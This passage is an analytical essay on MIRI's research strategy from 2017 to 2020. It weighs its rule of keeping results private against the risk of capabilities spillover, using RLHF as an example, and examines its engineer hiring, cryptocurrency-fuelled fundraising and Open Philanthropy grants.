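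Hobson's argument depends on his view that AGI was probably far enough away that many of the people who would make the eventual breakthroughs were still in training. Losing these readers would matter little if AGI were five years away, but if it were thirty years away, MIRI could be cutting itself off from most of the people who would finish the work. The rule is therefore harder to justify on long timelines, at least when it comes to training new researchers.

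### The effect on public output

MIRI's forecasts and grades of its own progress give a rough measure of what outsiders lost. Garrabrant took over the forecasting from Soares in 2018, and MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) gives his figures for February to December. Each score reflects the most important results in an area, so one large result counts for more than many small ones. Research that MIRI did not expect to make public soon doesn't count at all. The scores use the same five-point scale as before, with earlier ones converted to the categories of "Embedded Agency":

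| Research area | 2016 result | 2017 forecast | 2017 result | 2018 forecast | 2018 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Embedded world-models | 5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |
| Other | – | – | – | 2 | 2 |

Public progress held up fairly well in 2017, when MIRI was already keeping some research private. The biggest drop was in embedded world-models, from 5 to 2, but Soares had forecast exactly that, and no group can expect a result like logical induction every year. MIRI made much more progress on robust delegation than he expected, including significant progress on how an agent can trust its successor.

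In 2018 no area beat its forecast and three fell short. One of the low scores, a 1 for embedded world-models, was partly due to how Garrabrant dated a result by MIRI's Sam Eisenstat. Eisenstat had found a way to choose a reasoner's starting probabilities so that showing it true proofs in a carefully chosen order can't make its confidence in an unproved statement swing up and down. Garrabrant rated the result 2 but counted it towards 2017, when Eisenstat produced it, rather than 2018, when the write-up came out. Counting it towards 2018 would have raised that year's score to 2.

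MIRI warned against using these scores to measure its overall progress, because more of its 2018 research had stayed private than Garrabrant expected when he made the forecasts. A score of 1 could mean that the researchers found little, spent their time on the new program, or found something and kept it private. In each case, outsiders had less to read. MIRI registered no forecasts for 2019 because it could not predict what it would disclose, so outsiders also lost a yearly record in which MIRI had reported its misses.

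## Whether alignment research could speed up AI, and how timelines bear on it

MIRI's remaining reason for privacy was the fear of capabilities spillover, in which a result found for alignment also helps others build more powerful AI. In April 2017 MIRI said it wanted to avoid "marginally shortening AGI timelines", since that would leave less time for alignment research. In November 2018 Nate Soares set out the argument more fully. It goes roughly as follows:

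1. MIRI's research eventually succeeds, and people learn how to design powerful systems that they can align.
2. Some of the ideas behind this success also make AI more powerful.
3. If MIRI publishes those ideas, other researchers use them and build AGI sooner.
4. The lost time does more harm than the publication does good.
5. Nobody can tell in advance which ideas these will be.
6. MIRI should therefore hold its results back, possibly for a very long time, while it finds out where they lead.

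The argument is about research that succeeds, because Soares thought most of MIRI's expected impact came from those cases. A failed approach has much less to spill over, so MIRI could publish its dead ends at little risk. Soares called spillover "quite plausible" but gave no probability for it.

### Interval arithmetic and probability theory

Soares used one analogy for harmless results and another for risky ones.

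The harmless kind of result resembles interval arithmetic. A computer that keeps three decimal places stores the square root of 2 as 1.414, which is slightly too small, and later steps can make the error grow without anyone noticing. Interval arithmetic instead stores a lower and an upper bound, 1.414 and 1.415. Squaring both and rounding outwards gives 1.999 and 2.003, and the true answer, 2, is guaranteed to lie between them. This is a new kind of arithmetic, but it takes more computation and can't speed up anyone's calculations. Soares wrote that if MIRI's results were like this, MIRI should distribute them as widely as possible so that AI developers would adopt them.

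The risky kind resembles probability theory. It can't recognise a cat by itself, and a programmer can build an image classifier without thinking about it much, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. For example, a classifier typically gives each possible label a probability, and gradient descent then reduces the error

−log p

where p is the probability it gave to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the error is about 0.11 if p is 90% and 2.3 if p is 10%. This formula comes from maximum likelihood, a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher set out in 1922, before there were electronic computers.

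Fisher could not have foreseen image classifiers, because they depended on many ideas that nobody had yet had. This is why Soares thought it "very difficult to predict in advance" what an insight might lead to. But the same is true of most mathematics, and few people would want mathematicians to keep all of it private. Waiting to publish also helps only if the consequences become clear during the wait. Soares was thinking of five or ten years, but the image classifier that started the deep learning boom came in 2012, ninety years after Fisher's paper, so Fisher would have learned nothing about it by keeping his work private for a decade.

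Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member, wrote in the same update that MIRI had previously tried "paranoidly" to make sure logical induction wasn't dangerous before publishing it, although it involved no practical engineering. MIRI had done something similar with timeless decision theory, an earlier theory of rational choice, which it also eventually published.

The search for an alternative to gradient descent was riskier than either, because developers would adopt the alternative only if they could build powerful systems with it, and they would then have good reason to make it faster. This part of the program most needed to reach developers, but it was also the most likely to speed them up.

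### Why timelines cut both ways

New concepts take years to turn into working technology. Soares concluded that spillover matters less if AGI is near, because MIRI's ideas would have little time to influence capabilities research. He didn't rely on this conclusion, because he wanted a policy that would also be safe if timelines were long.

His fear of spillover therefore matters most if AGI is far away, while his wish to save time matters most if it is close. Together, the two reasons support privacy over a wide range of forecasts, so the rule doesn't depend on MIRI's 2017 estimate for 2035 being right. But by the same reasoning, the change in that estimate should have made MIRI slightly less worried about spillover.

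The April 2017 post hints that losing a year is worse when fewer years are left. A year is 10% of the remaining time if AGI is ten years away and 2.5% if it is forty. Short timelines therefore make spillover less likely to happen before AGI arrives, but more harmful if it does. Soares's view is plausible for abstract ideas that take decades to become useful, but less so for techniques that developers can use immediately.

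MIRI concluded from AlphaGo that AI needed fewer conceptual breakthroughs, which could mean that its research would speed up AI either less or more. If developers mostly needed more computing power, they had less use for new concepts from MIRI. But if only two breakthroughs were missing, for example, supplying one would halve the number left.

When Bensinger shared the update on LessWrong, a reader called rk compared two views on sharing research. On what rk called a MIRI-ish view, both intelligence and safety need many fundamental insights, so people should share work on them cautiously. On the view rk associated with Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, existing methods might be enough to build AGI, and research that helps only with aligning such systems is safer to share. Someone unsure which view is right, rk thought, could support both policies without one undermining the other. That seems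 correct, and it suggests that a publication rule should depend on the kind of research as well as on AI timelines.

### An example with numbers

Suppose that publishing a result is worth 2 to alignment, in arbitrary units, and has a 30% chance of causing spillover. Spillover costs 1 if AGI is near and 10 if it is far away, because other researchers then have longer to build on the idea. All these values are invented. The average value of publishing is

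- **if AGI is near:** 2 − 0.3 × 1 = 1.7
- **if AGI is far away:** 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1

and withholding is worth 0. If there is a 30% chance that AGI is near, publishing is worth 0.3 × 1.7 + 0.7 × (−1) = −0.19, so MIRI should withhold the result. At 50% it is worth +0.35, so MIRI should publish. The balance tips at about 37%. With only the risk of spillover to consider, a group that comes to expect AGI sooner should publish more.

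Writing up results also takes time, which is more valuable when there is less of it. Suppose the write-up costs 1.5 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is far away:

| Chance that AGI is near | Value of publishing, ignoring the write-up | Value of publishing, including the write-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.19 | −0.99 |
| 50% | +0.35 | −0.65 |

Withholding is now the better choice at both probabilities, and publishing would become worthwhile only if MIRI were about 88% sure that AGI was near. Soares's two reasons can therefore justify the same rule for people who disagree about timelines, as MIRI's staff did.

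The decision depends much more on the chance of spillover than on timelines, and a modest disagreement about spillover can reverse it. If that chance is 10%, publishing is worth 0.4 if AGI is near and 0.5 if it is far away, after subtracting the effort of the write-up, so MIRI should publish whatever it thinks about timelines. The chance of spillover above which MIRI should not publish rises only from about 16% to about 18% when the chance that AGI is near rises from 30% to 50%.

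In the same example, a delay could help if AGI is far away and MIRI could learn by waiting which results would spill over. It could then publish only the harmless 70% and gain 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 per result on average, before subtracting the effort of writing them up, instead of losing 1 by publishing everything. If AGI is near, knowing which results spill over wouldn't change MIRI's decision, because even a result that does is worth 2 − 1 = 1 and should be published. Soares's case for long delays therefore assumes that AGI is far enough away to allow them.

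### How likely was spillover?

MIRI's published work gives little reason to put the chance as high as 30%. Even logical induction had no practical use in machine learning. The analogy with probability theory makes this less reassuring, since two years is a short time for an abstract idea to find an application. The new program also aimed at something more useful than logical induction. Still, MIRI had been publishing for years and offered no example of its results speeding up AI.

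MIRI was also very small. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from the early 2020s, accepted an estimate of about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers and put the number of machine learning researchers at probably 100,000 or more. By those figures, ten researchers would make up about 3% of the safety field but only 0.01% of machine learning.

The difference in size between the two fields is a reason to publish even safety results that also help machine learning research. If an idea saved each field 100 person-years of work, and people could share that work evenly, 300 safety researchers would finish four months sooner, while 100,000 machine learning researchers would finish about nine hours sooner. But this calculation treats all research as interchangeable, and MIRI was looking for the kind of idea that can redirect a whole field.

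Other people might have found MIRI's results independently. If they would have done so two years later, withholding a result could delay it by at most two years. Independent discovery was probably less likely for MIRI's results than for most groups', because so few people were working on its questions. But that lack of interest also made it less likely that anyone would use MIRI's results to speed up AI.

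### The case of RLHF

The best evidence that alignment research can speed up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was developed outside MIRI. In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly. Christiano and other researchers concerned about safety developed the method, at first for simple behaviours in toy environments. In 2022 OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions, and later that year for ChatGPT.

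Richard Ngo, in *What just happened?* (2026), argued that alignment researchers had played a major role in advancing AI in this way. Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, thought the RLHF papers looked much like what someone with foresight would have written to maximise capabilities. He pointed out that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of a 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 model. He also described WebGPT, which let a language model browse the internet and which its developer John Schulman had justified partly by arguing that models able to look things up would be more honest. According to Ngo, WebGPT was the direct predecessor of ChatGPT, whose launch drew many billions of dollars into AI.

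Christiano disagreed about how much difference RLHF had made. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, he argued that training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and that it was becoming more certain that others would have developed RLHF anyway. He expected safety research in general to account for only a small part of progress in capabilities. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* replied that competition produces such improvements quickly only when many well-informed people are looking for them. Before ChatGPT, few researchers worked at the cutting edge and they faced little market pressure, so RLHF might have taken longer to appear.

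Christiano also thought that avoiding RLHF would create an "overhang", in which people would underestimate what AI could do and progress would be slower at first but more abrupt later. Ngo was suspicious of this reasoning because people had used it to defend speeding up one part of AI after another, each time assuming that some other part would remain the bottleneck.

How much RLHF sped up AI is hard to settle, because nobody can observe the world without it. The InstructGPT comparison measures which answers people liked, not how well the models could reason, but giving answers people like is enough to make a product more valuable. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes RLHF as commercially valuable partly because it makes models helpful and less likely to produce insults. MIRI itself had counted profits as a reason to expect AGI sooner.

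RLHF therefore supports Soares's claim that alignment research can spill over, and within about five years. It is weaker support for his rule. Anyone could foresee that companies would want models that follow instructions, so researchers had some way to tell that the work might spill over. Secrecy would not have prevented the spillover either, since OpenAI put the research into its own product. Ngo's history is a better argument for care in choosing projects and employers than for keeping results private. Ngo's history also concerns engineering on the kind of system that MIRI mostly avoided. Ngo wrote that he was not confident that speeding up AI had been bad for the world.

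### Other rules for publishing

Nick Bostrom considered most of these questions in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), before MIRI announced its rule. He thought openness about safety techniques "seems unambiguously good", provided it didn't lead to too much openness about other things. MIRI based its whole argument on that exception, so he and MIRI disagreed more about how often it applies than about the principle.

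Bostrom expected a little more openness to have only a modest effect on the speed of AI development, so he worried more about the final stage of a race to build advanced AI. If a leading developer needs six more months to make its system safe and everyone has the same algorithms, a less careful competitor can overtake it in that time.

This led Bostrom to the opposite conclusion from Soares about timelines. Bostrom argued that if advanced AI is far away, whatever a group publishes today will probably have spread everywhere by the final stage of development, so early openness does little harm. Soares thought publication was more dangerous if AGI was far away. They had different harms in mind: Bostrom was concerned with head starts, which shrink over the years as competitors catch up, while Soares was concerned with new lines of research, which can keep growing. Bostrom's reasoning fits an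 improvement to an existing algorithm, and Soares's fits a concept on the scale of probability theory.

Bostrom gave MIRI some support in his notes. If moving from closed to open is easier than the reverse, a group that starts by publishing gives up an option. He also wrote that safety research may be harder to divide among many people than other AI research, in which case safety would fall behind if the whole field sped up. Soares's belief that some confusions must be resolved before others has the same implication.

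But Bostrom thought safety research might especially benefit from outsiders, because people can fool themselves more easily about whether a system is safe than about whether it works. He allowed that an unusually altruistic group might do better without less conscientious participants, but warned that most groups will see themselves as unusually altruistic "whether or not they really are so".

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI distinguished research by subject, predicting that it would publish less overall but that sharing "safety, policy, and standards research" would become more important. MIRI was withholding the kind of research that OpenAI meant to share. Their policies differed partly because OpenAI built powerful systems and had capabilities research to withhold, while nearly everything MIRI produced was meant for alignment. OpenAI's rule also requires someone to tell safety research from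 capabilities research. MIRI thought this was often impossible in advance, and RLHF later made it look difficult even for work on existing systems.

Some more recent proposals welcome a degree of spillover. Gleave (2025), in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025 Opening Remarks*, argued that safety techniques should be so effective that they give developers a competitive advantage. Frontier developers now work in several countries, and he thought people were only as safe as the least safe model. That model's developer may never adopt a technique that would slow it down, such as interval arithmetic. Soares also wanted developers to adopt MIRI's work, but he hoped to choose which developers did so and when.

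*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) proposed that technical alignment papers should normally include a short assessment of how others might misuse the technique. The paper addresses the risk that malicious or irresponsible people would gain finer control over powerful systems, not the risk that AGI would arrive sooner. The assessment could also cover whether the research might speed up AI, which would let researchers publish while still making them consider that danger. This would work well for techniques like RLHF, whose uses people could foresee, but not for the unpredictable insights that MIRI feared most.

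## Hiring engineers and raising money for them

In December 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten new research staff within two years, most of them software engineers. Two years later it had added eight, and its yearly spending had almost tripled. Nate Soares gave three reasons for growing: more people could now do the work, donors had given MIRI more money, and MIRI was in a hurry. Only the third reason is directly related to timelines, so how much of the growth they explain depends on how much MIRI would have grown for the first two reasons alone.

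### Work for people other than mathematicians

Soares (2018) wrote in *2018 Update* that progress on the new research was "more scalable in researcher hours", meaning that MIRI could now turn the working hours of good engineers into research progress. Previously it had known how to do this only with an unusual kind of mathematician.

Agent Foundations researchers largely had to find their own questions, so MIRI needed people who very closely shared its sense of which questions mattered. Soares thought the new work gave clearer hints about what to try next, which let MIRI relax this requirement somewhat. An engineer could also build an experiment that a colleague had designed, without first choosing a research question. MIRI now wanted people as capable as a very good Google programmer, but didn't require a PhD, a machine learning background or research experience.

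In its December 2017 appeal to donors, MIRI said it didn't expect to run out of top-priority work for skilled people. But having enough work for more people doesn't mean that twice the staff would finish in half the time. Soares thought that researchers could resolve some confusions only in a fixed order.

Requirements other than technical skill also narrowed the pool of candidates. Engineers had to share MIRI's goals, and the projects MIRI found most exciting required them to be in Berkeley. The first two engineers it hired had unusually suitable backgrounds. Jesse Liptrap had worked at Google for four years and had a PhD in mathematics. Nick Tarleton had been lead architect at a search startup and had already worked with MIRI at its first summer fellows program.

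MIRI began looking for engineers before it described the new research in any detail. On 30 April 2017, the day it announced its shorter timelines, it advertised for software engineers to work mainly on projects related to machine learning. That December it still particularly wanted engineers with machine learning experience, but by November 2018 it no longer required any. It may therefore have decided to hire programmers before it knew what most of them would do.

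### What each reason could have achieved alone

If MIRI had had money but no new kind of work, it would probably have grown slowly to the 13 to 17 research staff it already had in mind and then stopped growing. In December 2017 it said that if it received more money than it could use to speed up hiring, it would probably start new initiatives on AI risk rather than put the extra into its existing programs.

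Even without extra money, MIRI could have grown slowly if it had suitable work for engineers. Its income in 2016 exceeded its spending by about $594,000, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. A surplus of that size every year would have paid for several engineers. But the autumn 2016 fundraiser raised $589,248 against a target of $750,000, and although later gifts made up the difference, MIRI told donors that it was "still fairly funding-constrained".

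Urgency alone would have given MIRI a reason to grow without the means to do it. Urgency can also be a reason not to hire, because recruiting and training take up the time of people who could be doing research, as they did with Buck Shlegeris. An organisation that expected AGI within three years would find it hard to justify a two-year hiring drive, but MIRI's forecast left much more time than that.

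Having suitable work and enough money would have been sufficient reason for MIRI to hire engineers. A research group with useful work for ten more people and the money to pay them would normally hire them whether it expected AGI in 2035 or 2060. If it expected AGI sooner, it might hire them over two years instead of five, or spend an unexpected gift instead of saving it.

This fits what MIRI wrote in April 2017. It drew two conclusions from its new timelines, neither of them about growth, and discussed expansion under a separate heading without mentioning timelines. Soares did connect growth with haste in November 2018, but that was nearly a year after the hiring drive began.

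### Who joined and who left

In April 2017 MIRI had just hired two research fellows, Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff. According to a MIRI newsletter reposted by the Future of Life Institute, another AI risk nonprofit, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had also joined by the middle of the year, but Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor, the leader of the AAMLS agenda, had left.

Some of the year's hiring only replaced the people who had left. MIRI had expected to spend about $2.25 million in 2017 but spent just under $2.1 million. In its review of the year, MIRI said the largest cause of the difference was the departure of its AAMLS researchers. MIRI also trained aspiring research engineers in trials over the summer and hired one of them.

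Progress towards the goal of ten was slow at first. In September, MIRI (2018) announced two new researchers. Shlegeris had been a software engineer at PayPal, and Ben Weinstein-Raun had worked on planning and prediction software at the self-driving car company Cruise. In its November fundraising appeal, MIRI (2018) reported that it was "up two research staff" and called ten a doable but ambitious goal. A few days later it announced that it had hired Edward Kmett, the Haskell developer.

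In its review of 2018, MIRI named Weinstein-Raun, James Payor and Kmett as the three researchers it had added that year. It left out Shlegeris without explaining why, though he may have started work before 2018. MIRI now thought it would most likely make six to eight hires by the end of 2019, though nine or ten still seemed quite possible.

The final count was at the top of that range. In December 2019 MIRI (2019) reported that it had eight more research staff than at the end of 2017, and that a ninth, Seraphina Nix, would start in February and bring the team to 20. Five of the eight had therefore joined in 2019, more than in the year when MIRI emphasized recruiting most.

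Not all the new hires were experienced engineers. Jeremy Schlatter had been a software engineer at Google and OpenAI, but Evan Hubinger had been a research intern at MIRI, and Nix was just finishing a degree in mathematics.

A team of 20 was only three to seven people larger than the one MIRI had planned before 2017. MIRI had always meant to reach 13 to 17 "slowly", so the new plan was mainly to get there sooner and then keep growing. In December 2019 MIRI still intended to add about ten more researchers by the end of 2021.

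### Workshops, internships and retraining

MIRI's main new recruiting method was a series of workshops called AI Risk for Computer Scientists. It ran them with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Each workshop lasted four and a half days, and MIRI paid all participants' expenses. Shlegeris admitted only people he thought were probably good enough programmers for MIRI to hire. Participants discussed AI risk, learned some of CFAR's techniques, and heard about the work of MIRI and other safety groups.

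A workshop like this suited MIRI because many people could program well enough, but few of them were already worried about AI risk, and even fewer shared MIRI's view of it. Soares wrote that many people who came across MIRI's ideas found them weird, and that some accepted them only after months or years. Several days of conversation gave MIRI a chance to explain its views and find out who was interested, which mattered more now that it kept most of its research private.

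MIRI held the first workshop in February 2018 and seven more that year. One participant, apparently Weinstein-Raun, joined MIRI full-time, and four became interns. About ten others had good prospects of joining within a year, and several went to work for other safety organisations.

MIRI's research staff grew by five in 2019, counting hires from every source. Unless several other researchers left, at most about half of those ten prospects had joined by the end of the year. This is still a reasonable result for an organisation that had only about eleven researchers when it set its goal. MIRI called the workshops the best way it knew to bring in talented people, ran eight more in 2019 and planned ten for 2020.

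The cost per workshop seems to have been modest. MIRI spent $273,568 on conferences and meetings in 2018, according to the tax filing reproduced in Civic Intelligence's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*. If all of that went on the eight workshops, they cost about $34,000 each on average. But the filing doesn't list the workshops separately, and some of their costs may appear under other headings.

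MIRI also hosted nine research interns in 2018, for about two and a half months each. They cost about $170,000 in total, or about $7,500 per intern per month. Higher pay helped MIRI attract interns with engineering skills, who had good offers elsewhere. It wanted to hire three of the nine and had made formal offers to two of them by the time it published its review.

The retraining program was smaller. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $150,000 to support skilled people for three to six months while they prepared for a career in alignment. MIRI made two grants in 2018, totalling $54,000. One recipient, Carroll Wainwright, became a research scientist at the Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies and nonprofits. The program was meant to bring people into the field, so counting only MIRI's own hires leaves out people like Wainwright and understates what the spending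 achieved.

MIRI and CFAR ran a two-and-a-half-week summer fellows program for mathematicians. It received more than 170 applications for 30 places in 2018, up from 50 for 20 places the year before. Interest in this kind of research was clearly growing, even though Soares expected to hire mainly engineers.

### Income and spending

The table combines fundraising figures and forecasts from MIRI with income, spending and net assets from the tax filings on ProPublica. Net assets are what MIRI owned minus what it owed. Where MIRI revised a forecast, the table gives both versions.

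| Year | Annual fundraiser | Income | Forecast spending | Actual spending | Net assets at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Target $750,000; raised $589,248 | $2.36M | $1.83M | $1.76M | $3.10M |
| 2017 | Targets $625,000, $850,000 and $1.25M; raised $2.50M | $5.94M | $2.25M | $2.12M | $7.65M |
| 2018 | Targets $500,000 and $1.2M; raised $947,000 | $5.71M | $2.8M, later $3.5M | $3.66M (MIRI's figure: $3.75M) | $8.91M |
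| 2019 | Target $1M | $4.76M | $3.5M, later $4.8M | $6.05M | $8.62M |

MIRI tracked donations slightly differently, and counted $5.85 million raised in 2017 and just over $5.1 million in 2018. Its spending figure for 2018 is higher than the tax filing's, partly because the filing spreads the cost of renovating an office over several years.

MIRI spent about $950,000 more in 2018 than it had forecast a year earlier, despite adding only three researchers. About $300,000 of the excess went on new offices. The landlord wanted a tenant from November, but MIRI couldn't move in until January, so it paid to secure the space early and then had to renovate it. Most of the rest went on recruiting. MIRI also raised the salaries of some staff who had accepted low pay to keep its costs down.

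By 2019 MIRI was spending about 70% more than it had forecast in December 2017, although it had hired fewer people than planned. Its total spending per researcher had risen from roughly $190,000 to $320,000. Kmett is the clearest example of MIRI's new willingness to pay more. He earned $428,513 in 2019, more than three times what Soares, who ran the organisation, earned. In its 2018 appeal, MIRI said the previous year's donations had let it hire senior people like him.

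MIRI had calculated that raising $850,000 in 2017 would let it carry out its full two-year plan, and that $1.25 million would let it add people about twice as quickly or pay higher salaries. It received $2,504,625 from 358 donors, according to its *Fundraising success* (2018), but then hired more slowly than in its basic plan. From the beginning of 2018, its main difficulty must therefore have been finding suitable people.

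### What MIRI told donors about timelines

MIRI connected growth with its new view of the future only indirectly in its 2017 appeal. It said that changes in this view had led it to go ahead with several research programs. The broader research gave it work for engineers, who were easier to find than independent researchers, so the team could "grow big, and grow fast". MIRI referred readers to the April update and Yudkowsky's fire alarm essay for the new view, but a donor who accepted the essay could equally have supported another safety group.

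MIRI based the targets on how fast it could grow while keeping a runway of a year and a half, meaning enough money to operate for that long, and did not use a date for AGI. In earlier years it had aimed for a one-year runway, and it said it wanted a longer one because it had grown. It also assumed that about a third of the donations it would receive by the start of 2019 would come in during the fundraiser.

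MIRI built up its reserves, as charities do when they expect to be around for a long time. This doesn't contradict its beliefs about AGI. An organisation that expected AGI within a few years would have had reason to spend its reserves faster, but MIRI's forecast wasn't nearly that short, and people are more likely to accept a job if they trust their employer to keep paying them.

MIRI also told its long-standing supporters that, because it had a longer runway, this might be a better year than usual to give to other projects, though it added that it knew of no better use for extra money. Such advice is unusual in a fundraising appeal, and it counts against the suspicion that MIRI was using the prospect of early AGI to press people for donations.

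The 2018 appeal was almost entirely about budgets and staff numbers. MIRI wanted to raise enough each year to cover the next year's spending. It expected to spend between $4.4 million and $5.5 million in 2019, with $4.8 million as its best guess. Most of the uncertainty was about how many researchers it would hire. MIRI had already raised about $4.3 million, so it set one target of $500,000 to cover its best guess and another of $1.2 million to cover the top of the range.

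MIRI didn't say in this appeal when AGI might arrive. It came closest when it quoted Soares's message to job applicants, which asked for people who took seriously the problem of becoming less confused about alignment "(quickly!)". To persuade donors, MIRI mostly described what it had been able to do with the previous year's money. It still believed haste was essential, as Soares had written only days earlier, but the 2018 appeal could convince a donor who had no opinion about timelines.

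### The cryptocurrency windfall

Many of MIRI's supporters owned cryptocurrency, and its price rose enormously in 2017. About 42% of MIRI's donations that year came in this form, or roughly $2.5 million. Four gifts account for nearly all of it:

- **An anonymous donor:** $1.01 million in Ethereum, in May.
- **Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of Ethereum:** about $764,000 in Ethereum, near the end of the December fundraiser, as MIRI reported.
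- **Christian Calderon:** $367,575 in Bitcoin.
- **The poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley:** $295,899 in Bitcoin, as part of a matching campaign.

This suggests that MIRI may instead have grown because it suddenly had the money to hire people. MIRI wrote that its success in 2017 let it proceed with its plans "with a lot more confidence".

The order of events counts against the strongest version of this explanation. MIRI was advertising for engineers in April, before the anonymous gift arrived in May. When it announced its goal of ten hires, it had raised about $3.16 million that year, and it received roughly another $2.7 million in the following weeks. The December gifts therefore can't have caused the goal, though the May gift may have made it more ambitious.

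MIRI could probably also have afforded the plan without any cryptocurrency donations. It ended 2016 with about $3.1 million. Its other donations came to about $3.4 million in 2017, one and a half times what it had raised in 2016, and about $3.9 million in 2018. After spending $2.1 million in 2017 and the $2.8 million it originally planned for 2018, it would have had about $5.5 million left. That would have covered about 19 months at the $3.5 million a year it had planned for 2019, slightly more than the runway it wanted.

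MIRI's actual choices were more expensive. If it had spent $3.75 million in 2018, it would have begun 2019 with about $4.5 million, enough for only nine months of that year's actual spending. The windfall therefore explains much of the increase in salaries, the better offices and the larger recruiting program, but much less of the decision to hire engineers. This calculation assumes that the other donors would have given the same amounts. It also includes donations that MIRI couldn't count on in advance, so the cryptocurrency gifts may have mattered more to its confidence than to its eventual balance.

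MIRI kept growing after the cryptocurrency boom ended. Prices fell sharply in 2018, and cryptocurrency made up only about 6% of that year's fundraiser, according to MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019). The fundraiser had 345 donors, compared with 358 the year before, but its total fell by 62% because there were fewer very large gifts. Across all of 2018, cryptocurrency still accounted for 23% of donations, mostly because a second anonymous investor had given $1.02 million in Ethereum.

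In 2019 MIRI spent about $1.3 million more than it received. It could do this comfortably because it had saved much of the windfall, which helped pay for hiring long after it arrived. MIRI still had more in reserve at the end of 2020 than at the end of 2017, and it held no fundraiser that winter. Its 2020 update described its funding as good, but Soares also reported there that the program MIRI had been hiring for had largely failed (MIRI, 2020).

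## Whether outsiders could check MIRI's claims

By 2019 MIRI was asking donors to take a lot on trust. It said that haste was essential, sought a million dollars in its year-end fundraiser, and kept private most of the research the money would pay for. Donors could not tell from this behavior whether the research was excellent or had made no progress without MIRI realizing it.

An invented example shows how much donors lose when a group stops publishing. Suppose a donor thinks there is a 50% chance that a research group is productive. If the group normally publishes, a productive one has an 80% chance of releasing a major result in any year, and an unproductive one has a 10% chance. If a year passes without a result, the probability that the group is productive falls to

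0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 18%

After three years without a result, the donor's estimate that the group is succeeding is about 1%. If the group instead keeps results private by default, the chance of a major release in a year might be 10% if it is succeeding and 5% if it is failing. The donor's estimate then falls from 50% to 49% after one year without a result, and to 46% after three. The donor can hardly find out that the group is failing unless the group admits it.

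### What outsiders could still check

| Evidence | What outsiders could examine | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier research | The definitions and proofs in *Logical Induction* | That the new program was as good |
| Public research from 2018 on | "Embedded Agency" and Evan Hubinger's work | How it compared with the private research |
| Staff | Their earlier careers and public projects | What they were achieving at MIRI |
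| Forecasts | MIRI's scores for its public progress up to 2018 | Its private progress |
| Spending | Tax filings and budgets | That the money produced useful research |

People's willingness to work at MIRI was better evidence for its claims than it might seem. A programmer who left a well-paid job for MIRI had usually learned more about it than a donor could, and had more to lose by being wrong. But MIRI looked for people who already shared its goals, so their willingness to join was weaker evidence than a sceptic's approval would have been.

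MIRI's claim about timelines came without probabilities, so outsiders could examine only the public evidence behind it, such as AlphaGo.

### Open Philanthropy's grants

Open Philanthropy, MIRI's largest institutional funder, was sceptical at first. When it gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016, it was not convinced that MIRI's approach was worth more than other kinds of safety research, and it had trouble judging the technical quality of the results. It also worried that a larger grant would look like a stronger endorsement than it intended.

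In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, and it now aimed to cover about half of MIRI's budget. Its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* attributes the grant mainly to a very positive review of logical induction by a machine learning researcher who was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was as enthusiastic about MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in AI safety by then, so it worried less about what a large grant would signal.

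Neither reason depended on when AGI might arrive. The grant rested on published MIRI work that an outsider had read, although other donors couldn't question the reviewer, whom Open Philanthropy did not name. After weighing its technical advisers' opinions together, Open Philanthropy was still sceptical of the research. It had become more confident only that MIRI's work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable, partly because the work was so different from other safety research. A funder that supports many projects can reasonably back one on those grounds even if it expects that project to fail.

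Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's technical AI grantmaking, had put the chance that MIRI's mathematical agenda would be very helpful at around 10%. That chance would be high enough to justify a grant if success were worth a hundred times the grant's cost. But MIRI's new program was a different line of research, and Dewey had not assessed it.

The next grant came in February 2019, three months after MIRI announced that it would keep results private by default. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* records an award of $2,652,500 over two years, on top of the 2017 grant. A committee that advised on support for the effective altruism movement had investigated the grant. Open Philanthropy wrote that the planned activities included the summer fellows program, workshops and internships, three activities that outsiders could observe to some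 extent. It also said that its view of the pros and cons of supporting MIRI was much the same as in earlier write-ups.

In April 2020 MIRI received its largest grant until then, $7,703,750 over two years. MIRI (2020) reported that about $1.46 million of this came through a partnership with Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Together with the second half of the 2019 grant, this brought Open Philanthropy's support to $4.38 million a year, roughly 60% of what MIRI expected to spend in 2020 and 2021. Open Philanthropy again referred to its earlier reasoning and said the committee had set the amount by combining its members' judgments.

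The connection to published work weakened as the grants grew. The 2017 grant followed a new assessment of a year-old result. By the 2020 grant, that result was more than three years old, and MIRI had moved much of its effort elsewhere. Committee members may have known more about MIRI than the public explanation conveys, but a small donor who treated the grant as a sign of quality was relying on MIRI's reputation both directly and through the grant.

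A funder that had come to trust MIRI's judgement could rationally keep paying for research it couldn't see, so none of this shows that the 2020 grant was a mistake. But the published result had changed a sceptic's mind in 2017, and under the new rule MIRI gave other sceptics fewer chances to be persuaded in that way.

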